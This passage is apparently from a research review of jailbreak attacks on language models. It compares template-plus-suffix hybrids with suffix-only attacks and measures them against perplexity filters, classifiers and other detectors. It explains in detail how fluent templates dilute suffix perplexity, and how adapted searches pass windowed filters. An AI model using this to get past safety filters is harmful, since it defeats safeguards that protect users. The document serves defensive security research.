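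The 0% success rate reported for PAIR against Gradient Cuff also conflicts with the defense's own evaluation. In that evaluation, PAIR succeeded 31% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 23% on Llama-2, while GCG succeeded 11% and 1% of the time. When Hu and colleagues adapted PAIR to attack the defended Vicuna, its success rate rose to 64%, higher than either hybrid's, even though it used no optimized tokens. They counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, which probably inflates these rates but is unlikely to explain a drop to zero. Ahmed and colleagues say in a footnote that their Gradient Cuff values come from a different benchmark, so the two columns may not be comparable.

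If the WordGame result against Gradient Cuff held up, it would suggest that a suffix can help a prompt avoid a detector even when it has no effect on the model's refusals. The suffix added nothing on the undefended model but appeared to raise the success rate from 0% to 57% with the defense in place. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the prompt gets through because the model begins by playing the game, which makes an early refusal less likely. That doesn't explain the difference the suffix appeared to make, because the model also plays the game without it, and Gradient Cuff stopped that version every time.

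The hybrid had an advantage against JBShield because it was new to the defense. Ahmed and colleagues used the published directions and thresholds, which Zhang, Zhai and colleagues had calculated from examples of other attacks. One of those attacks was the template and random-search hybrid of Andriushchenko and colleagues. With examples of that attack, JBShield lowered its success rate from 96% to 0% on Vicuna-7B and from 98% to 12% on Mistral-7B, the only model on which it still sometimes succeeded. Thirty examples of GCG with PAIR might have closed much of the gap on Vicuna, but the study did not test this.

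## A controlled comparison of template and suffix (2026)

In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) measured success rates for the template, the suffix, both and neither under the same conditions, which none of the earlier studies of hybrid attacks did. They tested Gemma-3-12B-it, an open chat model from Google released in 2025, using the handwritten template of Andriushchenko and colleagues. Nearly all of the hybrid's success came from the template, which had a 72% success rate with meaningless filler in place of the suffix. Optimizing the suffix added at most about six percentage points.

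This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 results on Llama-3-8B, where the template never worked by itself and always worked with a search. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team measured. Andriushchenko and colleagues searched for a suffix for each request and tested it on that request. Ben-Tov and Sharif found each suffix using one request and tested it on 100 others, so their scores measure universality.

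### Design

TROPT is an open-source toolbox that divides an attack into a target model, a loss, a search method, and the text and target opening used in the search. Researchers can replace one part and keep the rest. Papers on new attacks often change several parts at once, such as the search method and the loss, which makes it hard to tell which change helped.

Ben-Tov and Sharif started with a plain suffix attack called Base, which has the same layout and kind of target opening as GCG. Its search method is MAC, a version of GCG that also uses gradients from earlier steps. They then tried eight changes from earlier papers, one at a time, including putting the request and suffix inside the handwritten template.

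The requests came from ClearHarm, which FAR.AI published in 2025 as a more challenging dataset for testing jailbreaks. For Base and for each change, the search ran on 15 requests with three random seeds, which gave 45 suffixes. The universality of a suffix s is its average score on 100 other ClearHarm requests:

U(s) = (1/100) Σ score(response to request i with suffix s).

The judge, a model fine-tuned to apply the StrongREJECT rubric, gives each response a graded score rather than a pass or fail. For 100 responses, an average of 72% could therefore mean 72 perfect answers and 28 refusals, or 90 answers that each score 80% and 10 refusals.

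This design avoids several problems in the earlier studies. The suffix-only and hybrid conditions use the same search method, each suffix gets one response per request, and the judge does not affect when the search stops. The number of search steps may still differ between conditions. In a separate comparison of search methods, the researchers capped the total computation per run. If they did the same here, the hybrid had fewer steps than Base, because a long template increases the computation needed for each step.

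### The four conditions

| | Filler | Optimized suffix |
|---|---|---|
| **Without template** | 2% | below about 40% (median) |
| **With template** | 72% | at most about 78% |

The filler was a fixed row of punctuation marks. Without the template, requests with this filler scored 2%, meaning Gemma refused almost all of them. This baseline is much cleaner than the one in the tests by Chu and colleagues, where many plain questions succeeded.

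The paper's text gives ratios instead of a score for the suffix alone, but the Base median must be below about 40%. One of the other changes more than doubled that median and still ranked below the template, which averaged at most about 78% with a suffix.

The suffix's exact score makes little difference to the conclusion. If the suffix alone scored 21%, the independence benchmark for the combination would be 78%, the same as the best hybrid's score. The benchmark would be 75% if the suffix scored 10%, and 83% if it scored 40%. The hybrid is within about six points of the benchmark across this range, so there is no sign of a strong interaction. The calculation is rough because the benchmark assumes each attempt either succeeds or fails, while these scores are averages of grades.

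Filler is the right control for measuring what the search adds, because it keeps the layout of the prompt the same, but it doesn't show whether an attacker gains anything by including a suffix. An earlier version of the paper gave 82% for the template with no suffix. If that figure and the 72% are both right, filler makes the template less effective and the best optimized suffix recovers only part of the loss, so the attacker would do better to leave the suffix out.

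With 100 requests, a score of 72% has a margin of error of up to about nine points, so the gap between 72% and 82% could be chance if the two versions used different samples of requests. The six-point gain from optimization is also small relative to that margin, although some of the noise cancels if both conditions used the same requests.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also optimized each suffix on ten requests at once, with seven random seeds. Zou and colleagues had used this method to make suffixes more universal, and it usually had that effect here too when the template was absent. With the template, two of the variants scored lower than the template with filler.

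One possible reason is that the template had already made an agreeable opening very likely. The search would then have had almost no loss left to reduce, and it would have chosen tokens based on tiny differences unrelated to how well the model answered other requests. The loss at the start of the search would show whether this happened. The result could also be due to chance, since there were only seven runs. The earlier version of the paper, which used ten seeds, reported that adding an attention-based loss to the template consistently improved universality. In the later version, the same addition helped suffixes optimized on one request but hurt those optimized on ten.

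### Why the search did more in 2024

Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute the small gain to a ceiling effect: the template already works so well that a suffix can add little. This accounts for part of the contrast with Llama-3-8B, where the search had room to improve on every request.

But a high starting point did not stop the suffix search in the 2024 tests on GPT-4o and Mistral-7B. The templates alone succeeded 72% and 70% of the time, and the search raised both rates to 100%. On Gemma-3, where the templates also started at 72%, the search closed about a fifth of the gap to 100%.

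The highest achievable score on Gemma-3 may be below 100%, though. A graded judge can give less than full marks to an answer that complies but is vague or incomplete, and a suffix can't add knowledge the model lacks. The researchers already had a jailbroken copy of Gemma, which they used for another test. Its average score on the same 100 requests would indicate the realistic maximum for a jailbreak. If that were 80%, a hybrid scoring 78% would have almost no room to improve.

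The difference between universality and success on each request probably matters more. Suppose a template fails on 28 of 100 requests. An attacker who runs a separate search for each of the 28 might succeed on 25 of them, for a total of 97%. If the attacker instead uses one of those 25 suffixes on every request, and it works on only six of the 28, the total is 78%. With the same model, template and suffix, optimization adds 25 percentage points by the first measure and six by the second.

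Numbers like these are plausible. In the earlier tests of single-request suffixes on Gemma 2, only the strongest suffixes worked on a fifth or more of the requests. A suffix that did as well on the requests a template had missed would be fairly good, especially since those requests are probably the hardest.

Self-transfer also let the 2024 attack adapt an old suffix to a new request, which the universality test does not allow. A suffix that would work on a new request if two or three tokens were changed counts as a failure in the 2026 experiment, but the 2024 attack would probably have found those changes.

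Success on each request measures the threat from an attacker who can run a search against the target whenever a prompt fails, while universality measures the threat from someone who copies a finished prompt and changes only the request. The 2026 results suggest that the readable template provides nearly all of the attack's effect for the second kind of attacker, at least on this model.

The scoring also favored the 2024 attack, because its search could continue until the judge gave a perfect score. In the 2026 test, the suffix was fixed before the judge scored any response.

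The target model also matters. Andriushchenko and colleagues' main template scored 20% on Gemma-7B, an older and smaller model in the same family as Gemma-3. The template may do better on Gemma-3 because it is a long list of rules, which newer models are better at following. This is only a guess, since the requests and judges differed. Llama-3-8B must have resisted the template for some other reason, and a suffix had far more room to improve the attack there.

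Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by scoring each suffix from the template runs on the request it was optimized for. Ben-Tov and Sharif scored suffixes this way when they compared search methods, but those attacks had no template. They have published the suffixes from the template runs along with the model's responses, so the test would not require new searches. A high score on the original requests, compared with 78% on the others, would mean that optimization helps but that the benefit does not transfer to other requests. Repeating all four conditions on Llama-3-8B would show how much the results depend on using a template that already works.

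### Handwritten text as the start of the search

Another variant used a warm start, in which the search began from a short, readable handwritten instruction to answer with agreement instead of the random tokens used in Base. The warm start more than doubled the median universality, but the results varied much more from run to run.

The researchers did not report a score for the readable instruction before the search changed it, so the gain could come from the instruction, the search or both. The same question arose with the template, where a control showed that most of the success came from the readable text. If the instruction alone scored as high as the finished suffixes, the search would have added nothing to universality.

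The search could even have reduced universality. It favors tokens that make the target opening likely for one request. Nothing in that objective preserves an instruction that would also work on other requests, so the search may replace a meaningful word with a fragment that suits the current request. The large variance would make sense if some runs left most of the instruction readable and others broke it up early. Comparing universality with the share of the original words that survived would test this.

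Earlier work had found that starting the search from handwritten text instead of random tokens makes it faster and more likely to succeed on the request it targets. The new result suggests that the benefit can extend to other requests, though less reliably.

### Improving the suffix without readable framing

A suffix-only attack can also become stronger without a template or a readable start. Ben-Tov and Sharif replaced the standard target opening with the first words of a jailbroken Gemma copy's answer to the same request. Someone had disabled refusal in this public copy by removing the internal direction that refusal depends on.

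In a related variant, the search's target was the probabilities that the jailbroken copy assigned to every possible next token, rather than a fixed set of words. This follows *FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024), which aimed to improve on GCG partly because optimized strings may fail on tasks not used in the search. Both variants raised the median universality to more than 1.5 times that of Base and shifted the whole range of scores upward.

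A standard opening may be hard to elicit because the model wouldn't naturally begin that way. If so, the search has to produce that phrasing as well as overcome the refusal. EnJa, which also took its target from another model's answer, is consistent with this explanation.

Most comparisons in earlier sections used ordinary GCG with a standard target opening for the suffix-only condition, so some of a hybrid's apparent advantage might disappear against a suffix with a better target. When the search used ten requests at once, suffixes optimized for targets from the jailbroken copy reached about 2.9 times the Base median. If that median were 25%, for example, these suffixes would score about 72% with no readable framing, the same as the template with filler.

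Changing the loss had much less effect. None of the four alternatives consistently improved suffixes optimized on one request. Two of them, an attention-based loss and one that ignores target tokens once they are likely enough, did worse than Base in that setting but reached about 1.5 times Base's median when the search used ten requests.

### How far the result extends

The comparison used only one model and one template. The results on Llama 3.1, where this template may have hurt the attack, and on R2D2, which resisted one template but not another, show how much the choice of either can matter. A suffix could contribute much more to the attack's success in a four-cell comparison with a weaker template, or on a model that detects this one.

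The sample of requests is also small. The 45 suffixes for each variant come from three searches on each of only 15 requests, and searches on the same request are not independent evidence. If a few of those requests produced unusually universal suffixes, the average would overstate how universal such suffixes are across requests of this kind. The researchers also drew the search and test requests from the same dataset, so the scores do not measure how well the suffixes would work on other types of harm.

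*Black-box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable… Attacks Are All You Need* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) points out that jailbreak researchers do not yet have an equivalent of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing defenses of image classifiers. It warns that a badly designed attack can make a model look more robust than it is. In the 2026 experiment, for example, testing Gemma-3 with Base alone would have given a median below 40%, although a template from 2024 could jailbreak the model far more often with no search.

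*Jailbreak Foundry*, by Fang, Zheng and colleagues, addresses part of this problem with a system that turns published attacks into programs and runs them all under the same conditions. It reproduced 30 attacks and usually matched the success rates in the original papers. This is mild evidence that differences between studies, such as the one between the 2024 and 2026 results, come more often from different conditions than from faulty measurements. But running complete attacks does not separate the template's effect from the suffix's. To do that, researchers would have to rerun each hybrid with one part replaced by filler, and again with that part left out.

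## Detecting hybrid prompts with perplexity filters and classifiers

On Gemma-3, the optimized suffix added little to the template's success rate, but it could still make the prompt easier to detect. The template's fluent text lowers the prompt's average perplexity, which can let the suffix through a perplexity filter, but a trained classifier can recognize the template's fixed wording. Chu and colleagues tested the hybrid attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues against both kinds of detector. The perplexity filter let every prompt through, while Prompt Guard, a small classifier, caught them all.

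A perplexity filter needs only the prompt's text and a language model to score it, and that model can be much smaller than the one being protected. By contrast, JBShield needs the target model's activations, and Gradient Cuff needs replies sampled from the target model.

### How a template dilutes a suffix

The simplest filter computes the perplexity of the whole prompt and rejects the prompt if it exceeds a threshold. Defenders often set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in a test set. *ArtPrompt* (2024) did this with AdvBench and GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, and got a threshold of about 176. Plain harmful requests pass such a filter by design, since refusal training is supposed to handle them.

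Because perplexity depends on an average, a long fluent passage can offset a short strange one. Suppose a prompt has 380 tokens of readable text with an average negative log-probability of 3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), followed by a 20-token suffix that averages 9 nats. The perplexity of the whole prompt is

exp( (380 × 3 + 20 × 9) / 400 ) = exp(3.3) ≈ 27.

The readable text alone has a perplexity of about 20 and the suffix alone about 8,100, but the whole prompt looks almost as ordinary as the template. If the same suffix followed a bare 20-token request that also averaged 3 nats per token, the prompt's perplexity would be exp(6), or about 403, and a threshold of 176 would catch it.

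Making the suffix stranger would hardly change this. To raise the 400-token prompt's perplexity to 176, the suffix would have to average about 46 nats per token, or a probability of roughly 1 in 10²⁰ for each token. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary would average only 10.4 nats. The defender could lower the threshold to 25, but a lot of harmless text scores higher than that.

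The proportions in this example are realistic. Andriushchenko and colleagues used suffixes of about 25 tokens, and Chu and colleagues found that the hybrid's prompts averaged more than 300 tokens, compared with 15 for the plain questions.

### What a window recovers and what it costs

A windowed filter scores short stretches of the prompt separately and uses the highest score. In the example, any 10-token window inside the suffix scores about 8,100, however long the template is.

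The windows can be fixed chunks or slide along the prompt one token at a time. Fixed chunks take less compute to check but can split a short suffix. If half of a 10-token suffix falls in one chunk and half in the next, with fluent text filling the rest, each chunk has a perplexity of about 403. A sliding window will cover exactly those 10 tokens at one position and measure a perplexity of 8,100.

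The disadvantage of checking perplexity in chunks is that one odd stretch in a harmless prompt can trigger the filter. If each 10-token chunk of ordinary text has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, and the chunks are independent, a 400-token prompt has a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 4,000-token document has a 33% chance. Unusual material tends to cluster, so real chunks are not independent, but long inputs will still cause more false alarms at the same threshold.

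Ordinary prompts contain many stretches that are hard to predict. In a list of surnames or part numbers, knowing one item barely helps predict the next, and code can contain file paths, keys and variable names that the scoring model has never seen. A small change in spelling can also raise perplexity sharply. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a four-word sentence praising a film. GPT-2 gave the sentence a perplexity of 137, and doubling its last letter raised that to 1,045.

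Non-English text is a problem even for whole-prompt filters. Chu and colleagues set their GPT-2 threshold slightly above the highest score among their English questions, and the filter flagged 86% of the prompts that an attack had translated into Zulu. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a study of detecting machine-written text, found GPT-2 less reliable on multilingual text and attributed this to its mostly English training data. A multilingual scoring model would probably reduce false alarms on non-English text, but any model will predict some languages less accurately than others.

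### The first tests, in 2023

Alon and Kamfonas proposed one of the first perplexity filters for jailbreaks. Nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000, according to *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026). A threshold alone also rejected harmless prompts, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on perplexity and prompt length. Length helps because a short prompt with high perplexity could be a harmless fragment. They acknowledged that the method did not work on handwritten jailbreaks.

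In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain and colleagues tested two perplexity filters on five small chat models, one scoring the whole prompt and the other scoring fixed 10-token windows. Both caught virtually every GCG prompt. The whole-prompt filter also rejected an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter rejected an average of 9%, ranging from 2% to 16% across models. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high for a filter that blocks prompts outright, and suggested using perplexity to decide which prompts need further checks.

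Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the filter and changed GCG to favor low perplexity as well as compliance. The resulting prompts nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and by then the attack worked no better than a plain request. They concluded that the available search methods could not satisfy both goals. None of these tests used a template, so the short request before the suffix did little to lower the prompt's average perplexity.

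### The hybrid under whole-prompt and windowed filters

Chu and colleagues compared suffixes, readable attacks and the hybrid under the same whole-prompt filter. They also tested classifiers and erase-and-check, a defense that deletes tokens from the prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. The table gives the share of attack prompts that got past each defense.

| Attack | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard | Erase-and-check | Llama Guard 3 |
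|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 20% | 70% | 27% |
| PAIR | 99% | 85% | 49% | 42% |
| Three handwritten templates | 100% | 0% | 1–12% | 13–50% |
| Hybrid | 100% | 0% | 7% | 10% |

The perplexity filter lowered GCG's success rate from 57% to 9%. The hybrid's success rate stayed at 87%, as expected from the dilution example. According to *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025), the filter in the benchmark JailbreakBench also averages perplexity over the whole prompt, so it has the same weakness.

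Mura and colleagues tested the hybrid against a filter that used a sliding 10-token window instead. They scored every prompt with a version of Llama-3-8B and set the threshold so that the filter flagged 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts. On nine chat models without special defenses, the hybrid succeeded on 48% to 94% of 159 HarmBench requests before filtering. With the filter, it succeeded on at most five requests (3.1%) on any model, and GCG succeeded on none.

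This is strong evidence that measuring perplexity in windows can catch prompts that are missed when perplexity is averaged over the whole prompt, although the two studies also used different scoring models and thresholds. It is weaker evidence that the suffix caused the filter to flag the hybrid. The same filter blocked every successful AutoDAN prompt, even though those contain no optimized suffix. It also reduced PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-13B from 66% to 19%. Mura and colleagues attribute this to short stretches of high perplexity in long readable prompts. The hybrid's template could contain such stretches too, so a proper test would run the template through the filter without the suffix.

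The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The 0.5% figure reflects three false alarms among 600 harmless prompts, so the true rate on similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.5%. The harmless prompts came from three general collections of instructions and conversations, so a service that handles source code or many languages would have to set its own threshold, probably a higher one.

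### Attacks that adapt to the filter

The hybrid that Mura and colleagues tested had not been adapted to the filter. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) compared attacks after modifying each one to pass a windowed filter. Its threat model, which specifies what an attacker may do, required every successful prompt to stay below a fixed perplexity.

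Their filter uses word-pair counts instead of a neural network. An N-gram model predicts each token from the N − 1 tokens before it, and Boreiko and colleagues used pairs, so N is 2. The probability of a token is how often it follows the previous token in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, forum posts and scientific papers, divided by how often the previous token occurs. The researchers added one to every pair's count so that unseen pairs do not have zero probability. The perplexity of a window of W tokens is then

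( Π 1 / P(token | previous token) )^(1/(W − 1)).

The same measure applies to every target model, computing it takes only a table lookup, and anyone can check which pairs made a prompt look unusual. It also doesn't rely on a neural scoring model that an attacker could fool.

Boreiko and colleagues used sliding windows of eight tokens and a perplexity threshold of 38,276, which let through 99.9% of natural text. This filter allows an occasional unseen pair of adjacent tokens but not a long run of them. For example, if an ordinary pair has a probability of 1 in 100 and an unseen pair 1 in a billion, a window with two unseen pairs among its seven has a perplexity of 10,000 and passes. A window with three has a perplexity of 100,000 and fails.

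The table shows average success rates on ten open models, all running with Llama 2's safety instructions. Only the adapted versions had to pass the filter.

| Attack | Original, no filter | Adapted, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Template with random search | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

BEAST is a search method designed to choose likely tokens from the start. The filter blocked almost all of the original GCG and hybrid prompts, but the success rates of the adapted searches fell by only four and seven percentage points. The adapted hybrid's success rate fell most on Llama-2-7B, from 82% to 63%, and barely changed on Llama-3.1-8B, from 97% to 96%. Part of the reason is that the original suffixes for Llama-2-7B relied heavily on pairs that never occurred in the training text, while those for Llama-3.1-8B were already closer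 to natural text.

This contradicts the 2023 conclusion that a search cannot achieve both compliance and low perplexity, and Boreiko and colleagues argue that the earlier result gave a false sense of security. The results may differ partly because their adapted attacks only had to keep perplexity below a limit, whereas Jain and colleagues' GCG kept lowering perplexity at the expense of compliance. The limit was also lenient, and a stricter one would presumably reduce the attacks' success more.

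Boreiko and colleagues concluded that attacks based on token search outperform attacks written by language models, even when text has to look fairly natural. Their averages support this, but the hybrid's large lead doesn't show what its suffix contributed, because they did not test the template alone. GCG, which has no template, did only moderately better than AutoDAN and PAIR. The comparison also provides little evidence of how the hybrid would do if it were adapted to the stricter filter of Mura and colleagues. Testing this would show whether the 3.1% figure reflects a filter that is hard to evade or only an attack that wasn't designed to evade it.

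### Prompts with nothing unusual to find

A perplexity filter is not triggered by an attack that is fluent throughout, because fluent text has low perplexity. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) showed this with attacks planted in emails that the model reads. The filter worked extremely well against a search that produces unreadable tokens, but poorly against readable attacks.

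Pratap and colleagues audited six defenses in 2026 using 100 readable jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. For each defense, they stated what it assumes about an attack, predicted how it would fail if that assumption was wrong, and tested it on six recent open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Their perplexity detector, which used a sliding 10-token window, flagged none of 3,000 records, including 346 in which the model complied.

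The 3,000 records come from only 100 different prompts, each tested on six models at five thresholds. If the lowest threshold flags nothing, the four higher ones can't either. With no detections among 100 prompts, the true detection rate for similar prompts could still be about 3%. The audit also did not measure how many harmless prompts a lower threshold would reject, although Pratap and colleagues argue that it would reject most of them.

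The audit's result seems to conflict with that of Mura and colleagues, whose detector used a window of the same length and caught every AutoDAN prompt and most successful PAIR prompts. The thresholds may explain the difference. Mura and colleagues set theirs just above the scores of nearly all harmless prompts, while the audit used five preset values. AutoDAN and PAIR prompts may also contain odder phrasing than jailbreaks people wrote and shared. Running both detectors on both sets of prompts would show whether the thresholds or the prompts account for the difference.

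These readable prompts often failed even though they passed the filter. Without any defense, four of the six models refused all 100, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. The other single-prompt defenses in the audit made no consistent difference either. The best reduced the average success rate by less than three percentage points, and one that randomly changes characters and takes a majority vote raised the success rate on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. Some of this is noise between runs. For example, Gemma 4's success rate rose from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter, but the filter flagged nothing, so it can't have caused the increase.

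A token search can also produce fluent text without a separate template. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method on 48 JailbreakBench requests, against a filter strict enough to reject 10% of real users' harmless prompts.

| Model | GCG, no filter | GCG, filter | Fluent search, no filter | Fluent search, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 0% | 85% | 85% |
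| Qwen-2.5-7B | 69% | 0% | 98% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | 4% | 0% | 71% | 71% |

The filter had no effect on PAIR, TAP or AutoDAN either, but it rejected two of the 48 plain requests on Mistral-7B. It would be too strict for most services, yet it stopped only the unreadable attacks. GCG's success rates without a filter are unusually low on the Llama models, partly because Turbal and colleagues compressed the models to save memory. On the uncompressed Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded 25% of the time.

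Not all token search methods produce high-perplexity suffixes. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) produced suffixes with a median perplexity of 23, at least a thousand times lower than GCG's. A perplexity filter that catches GCG may miss a hybrid prompt because the template lowers the prompt's average perplexity, or because the suffix itself is fluent. Measuring perplexity over a shorter window helps only in the first case.

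### Recognizing the template

Prompt Guard, an 86-million-parameter classifier from Meta, flags prompts that match patterns learned from a large collection of attacks, rather than prompts that contain unusual text. In tests by Chu and colleagues, it stopped every prompt built on the three handwritten templates and every hybrid prompt, reducing the hybrid's average success rate from 87% to 0%. PAIR's success rate fell only from 64% to 56%.

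Chu and colleagues attribute this to how similar the prompts are to one another. An attack that starts from a fixed template produces hundreds of prompts with mostly the same text, which a classifier can learn to recognize. PAIR writes a different prompt for each request, so a classifier has less repeated text to learn from. Prompt Guard probably recognized the same template that lowered the hybrid's perplexity.

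The suffix might also have contributed, because Prompt Guard caught 80% of GCG prompts. But it caught all the handwritten prompts, which had no suffix, so the template alone would have been enough if it was as recognizable as those three. Chu and colleagues did not try rewording the template. The detection rate would fall sharply after a rewording if Prompt Guard recognizes particular text, but would stay high if it has learned something more general about prompts that try to control a model's reply.

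Results from erase-and-check also hint that the template makes a prompt easier to detect. The method is meant to counter added strings such as suffixes, since deleting the right tokens should expose the harmful request. Yet it caught only 30% of GCG prompts, compared with 93% of hybrids. Deleting a hybrid's suffix still leaves the template, which the safety filter apparently flagged. Llama Guard 3 also caught more hybrids (90%) than GCG prompts (73%). The template seems to have hurt the attack in both cases, although the GCG and hybrid suffixes came from different searches.

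These results cover only attack prompts, so they give no false-alarm rates. A classifier that reacts to role-play, long lists of rules or instructions about reply format could also reject many legitimate prompts, since developers routinely write such instructions.

Chu and colleagues also ran all eight of their defenses together. Success rates fell to 0% for the hybrid and all the handwritten templates and to 2% for GCG, but PAIR still succeeded 16% of the time and TAP 19%. A combined system would also produce more false alarms. If each of eight detectors independently flagged 1% of harmless prompts, together they would flag almost 8%.

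Classifiers can also check the model's reply, where the harmful content appears regardless of how the prompt looked. In *Logit-Gap Steering*, applying Llama Guard 3 to the replies of 13 models reduced the success rate from 65% to 8.5% for GCG and from 77% to 17.5% for the fluent suffixes.

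## What the search costs and what access it needs

Anyone can reuse a template without further work, but each new suffix requires a search, which takes computing time and usually needs more access to the target model than a chat window gives. A template that barely changes the final success rate could still help an attacker by shortening the search or by making it possible with less access. Several studies found that a better starting point shortens a search considerably, but none of them timed the same search with and without a template, so it is unknown how much the template itself shortens it.

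### Ways of counting cost

Researchers measure the resources a search uses in queries, iterations, GPU time or FLOPs (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps). Queries matter most on a closed model, because the provider charges for them and can limit or monitor them. An iteration is one round of the search, and the amount of computation it takes depends on the method. The random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues tries one changed suffix per iteration, which took about 0.3 seconds on an A100, a data-center GPU. Each GCG iteration computes gradients and then tries hundreds of candidates. Jia, Pang and colleagues (2025) measured 5.4 seconds per GCG iteration in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, on the same type of GPU though with a different target model.

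GPU time depends on the code as well as the method. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran 500 steps of GCG on Gemma-3-12B with two programs, using the same settings and type of GPU. The programs reached about the same loss, but one took 60 minutes on average and the other 149.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures compute in FLOPs because they do not depend on the hardware and put gradient steps, calls to an attacker model and queries to a judge on one scale. A model with N parameters needs roughly 2NL FLOPs to read L tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a 400-token hybrid prompt takes about 6.4 trillion FLOPs and a 50-token prompt with only a request and a suffix takes 0.8 trillion, so each try with the template uses eight times as much compute.

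Most of that extra computation is avoidable. The template and the request stay the same from one try to the next, so if they come before the suffix, a program can store the model's intermediate results for them and compute only what follows. *Accelerating Suffix Jailbreak attacks with Prefix-Shared KV-cache* (2026) develops this kind of caching for suffix attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured their run time without caching.

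None of these measures includes the hours people spend writing templates. Andriushchenko and colleagues did not report how long theirs took. Few researchers log such hours, and there is no obvious way to convert them into queries or FLOPs. The writing time per request depends on how often people reuse the template, and someone who copies a published one spends no time writing it. A template that took 20 hours to write works out to 24 minutes per request over 50 requests and about 14 seconds over 5,000.

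When a template stops working, as the default one did on GPT-4o, someone has to write a new one by hand. Comparing attacks only by GPU time therefore understates the work that goes into developing a hybrid.

### Run times in 2024 and 2025

Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 iterations per search and up to ten restarts, although one run was usually enough. On Llama-3-8B, 4,000 iterations took 20.9 minutes on one A100. At that speed, 10,000 iterations would take 52 minutes, and ten full runs would take almost nine hours. With self-transfer, fewer than 10% of requests needed 4,000 iterations, and most needed fewer than 200, which would take about one minute. The whole experiment took no more than a few hours.

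Ahmed and colleagues, at Purdue University, reported that generating a complete GCG and PAIR prompt for Vicuna-7B or Llama-3-8B took 18 to 20 seconds on average. In the 2024 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, most requests took one minute or less, and only the hardest took 20.9 minutes. The time for most requests is the fairer comparison, but even that is inexact because Ahmed and colleagues optimized a single token, compared with about 25 in the 2024 study.

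Finding a prompt that works could take longer than the average reported by Ahmed and colleagues, who allowed up to 50 tries per request, because that average may cover only one try. Their experiments took more than 200 GPU-hours in total. Spread over 850 requests, three models and two hybrids, that is over two minutes of GPU time per attack, although the total also includes the tests against defenses.

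### Why a better start shortens the search

Suppose random search keeps one in 20 of the changes it tries, and each change it keeps doubles the probability of the target word. Raising that probability from one in a billion to one in two takes about 29 doublings, or 580 tries. Starting from one in a thousand takes about nine doublings, or 180 tries. Real searches are less regular, and if improvements become harder to find as the search goes on, a higher starting probability saves fewer tries than this example suggests, because it mostly skips the easy part.

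In 2023, Liu and colleagues introduced AutoDAN, an early attack that starts from handwritten text. Ben-Tov and Sharif cite it for the finding that such a start speeds up the search. However, in tests by Jia and colleagues, AutoDAN succeeded on 96% to 100% of requests to three weakly protected models but on only 26% of requests to Llama-2-7B, where GCG reached 54%.

I-GCG, an improved version of GCG by Jia and colleagues, starts from a suffix already found for an easier request. They developed this independently of self-transfer, which applies the same idea to random search. I-GCG also changes the target opening and can replace several tokens in one step. Jia and colleagues tested each change separately on 50 AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B.

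| Version | Success rate | Average iterations | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCG | 54% | 510 | 38.3 hours |
| Better start | 68% | 180 | 13.5 hours |
| Several tokens per step | 72% | 418 | 31.9 hours |
| New target opening | 82% | 955 | 71.6 hours |
| All three | 100% | 55 | 4.2 hours |

The drop from an average of 510 iterations to 180 probably exaggerates the benefit of the better start. Ordinary GCG could run for 1,000 iterations, while searches with the better start seem to have been limited to 500. If the averages include failed searches, GCG's 23 failures contribute 460 of the 510 iterations in its average. Stopping those searches at 500 would have lowered the average to about 280, which is a fairer figure to compare with 180.

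The total times also seem to leave out the search for the starting suffix, because 55 iterations on each of 50 requests, at about 5.5 seconds per iteration, already take 4.2 hours. That search was limited to 1,000 iterations, or about an hour and a half. This adds little per request for an attacker with 50 requests, but it could cancel the saving for an attacker with only one.

On Llama-2-7B, the template with random search succeeded on 50% of requests from an ordinary start and 100% with self-transfer. I-GCG, which uses no template, reached 82% and 100% under the same conditions. A suffix-only search can therefore match the hybrid on this model if it has gradients, a better target opening and a good start. The template may still have reduced the computation needed, since random search uses no gradients and each of its iterations is much faster.

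### Search methods with equal compute

Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods on four open models, including two released in 2025 and one in 2026. Each method ran on 15 requests with three random seeds and could use up to 3×10¹⁷ FLOPs, about as much as one run of the original GCG. They ranked the methods by the lowest loss each reached without a template.

PAL and MAC, two variants of GCG, came first, with average ranks of about 3 and 3.5, compared with 4.5 for GCG itself. HotFlip, an older method that picks replacements from the gradient without checking their true loss, came last. PAL's lead over GCG was statistically significant, but its lead over MAC was not. Methods that reached lower loss usually produced more successful jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.90 between the rankings by loss and by jailbreak success.

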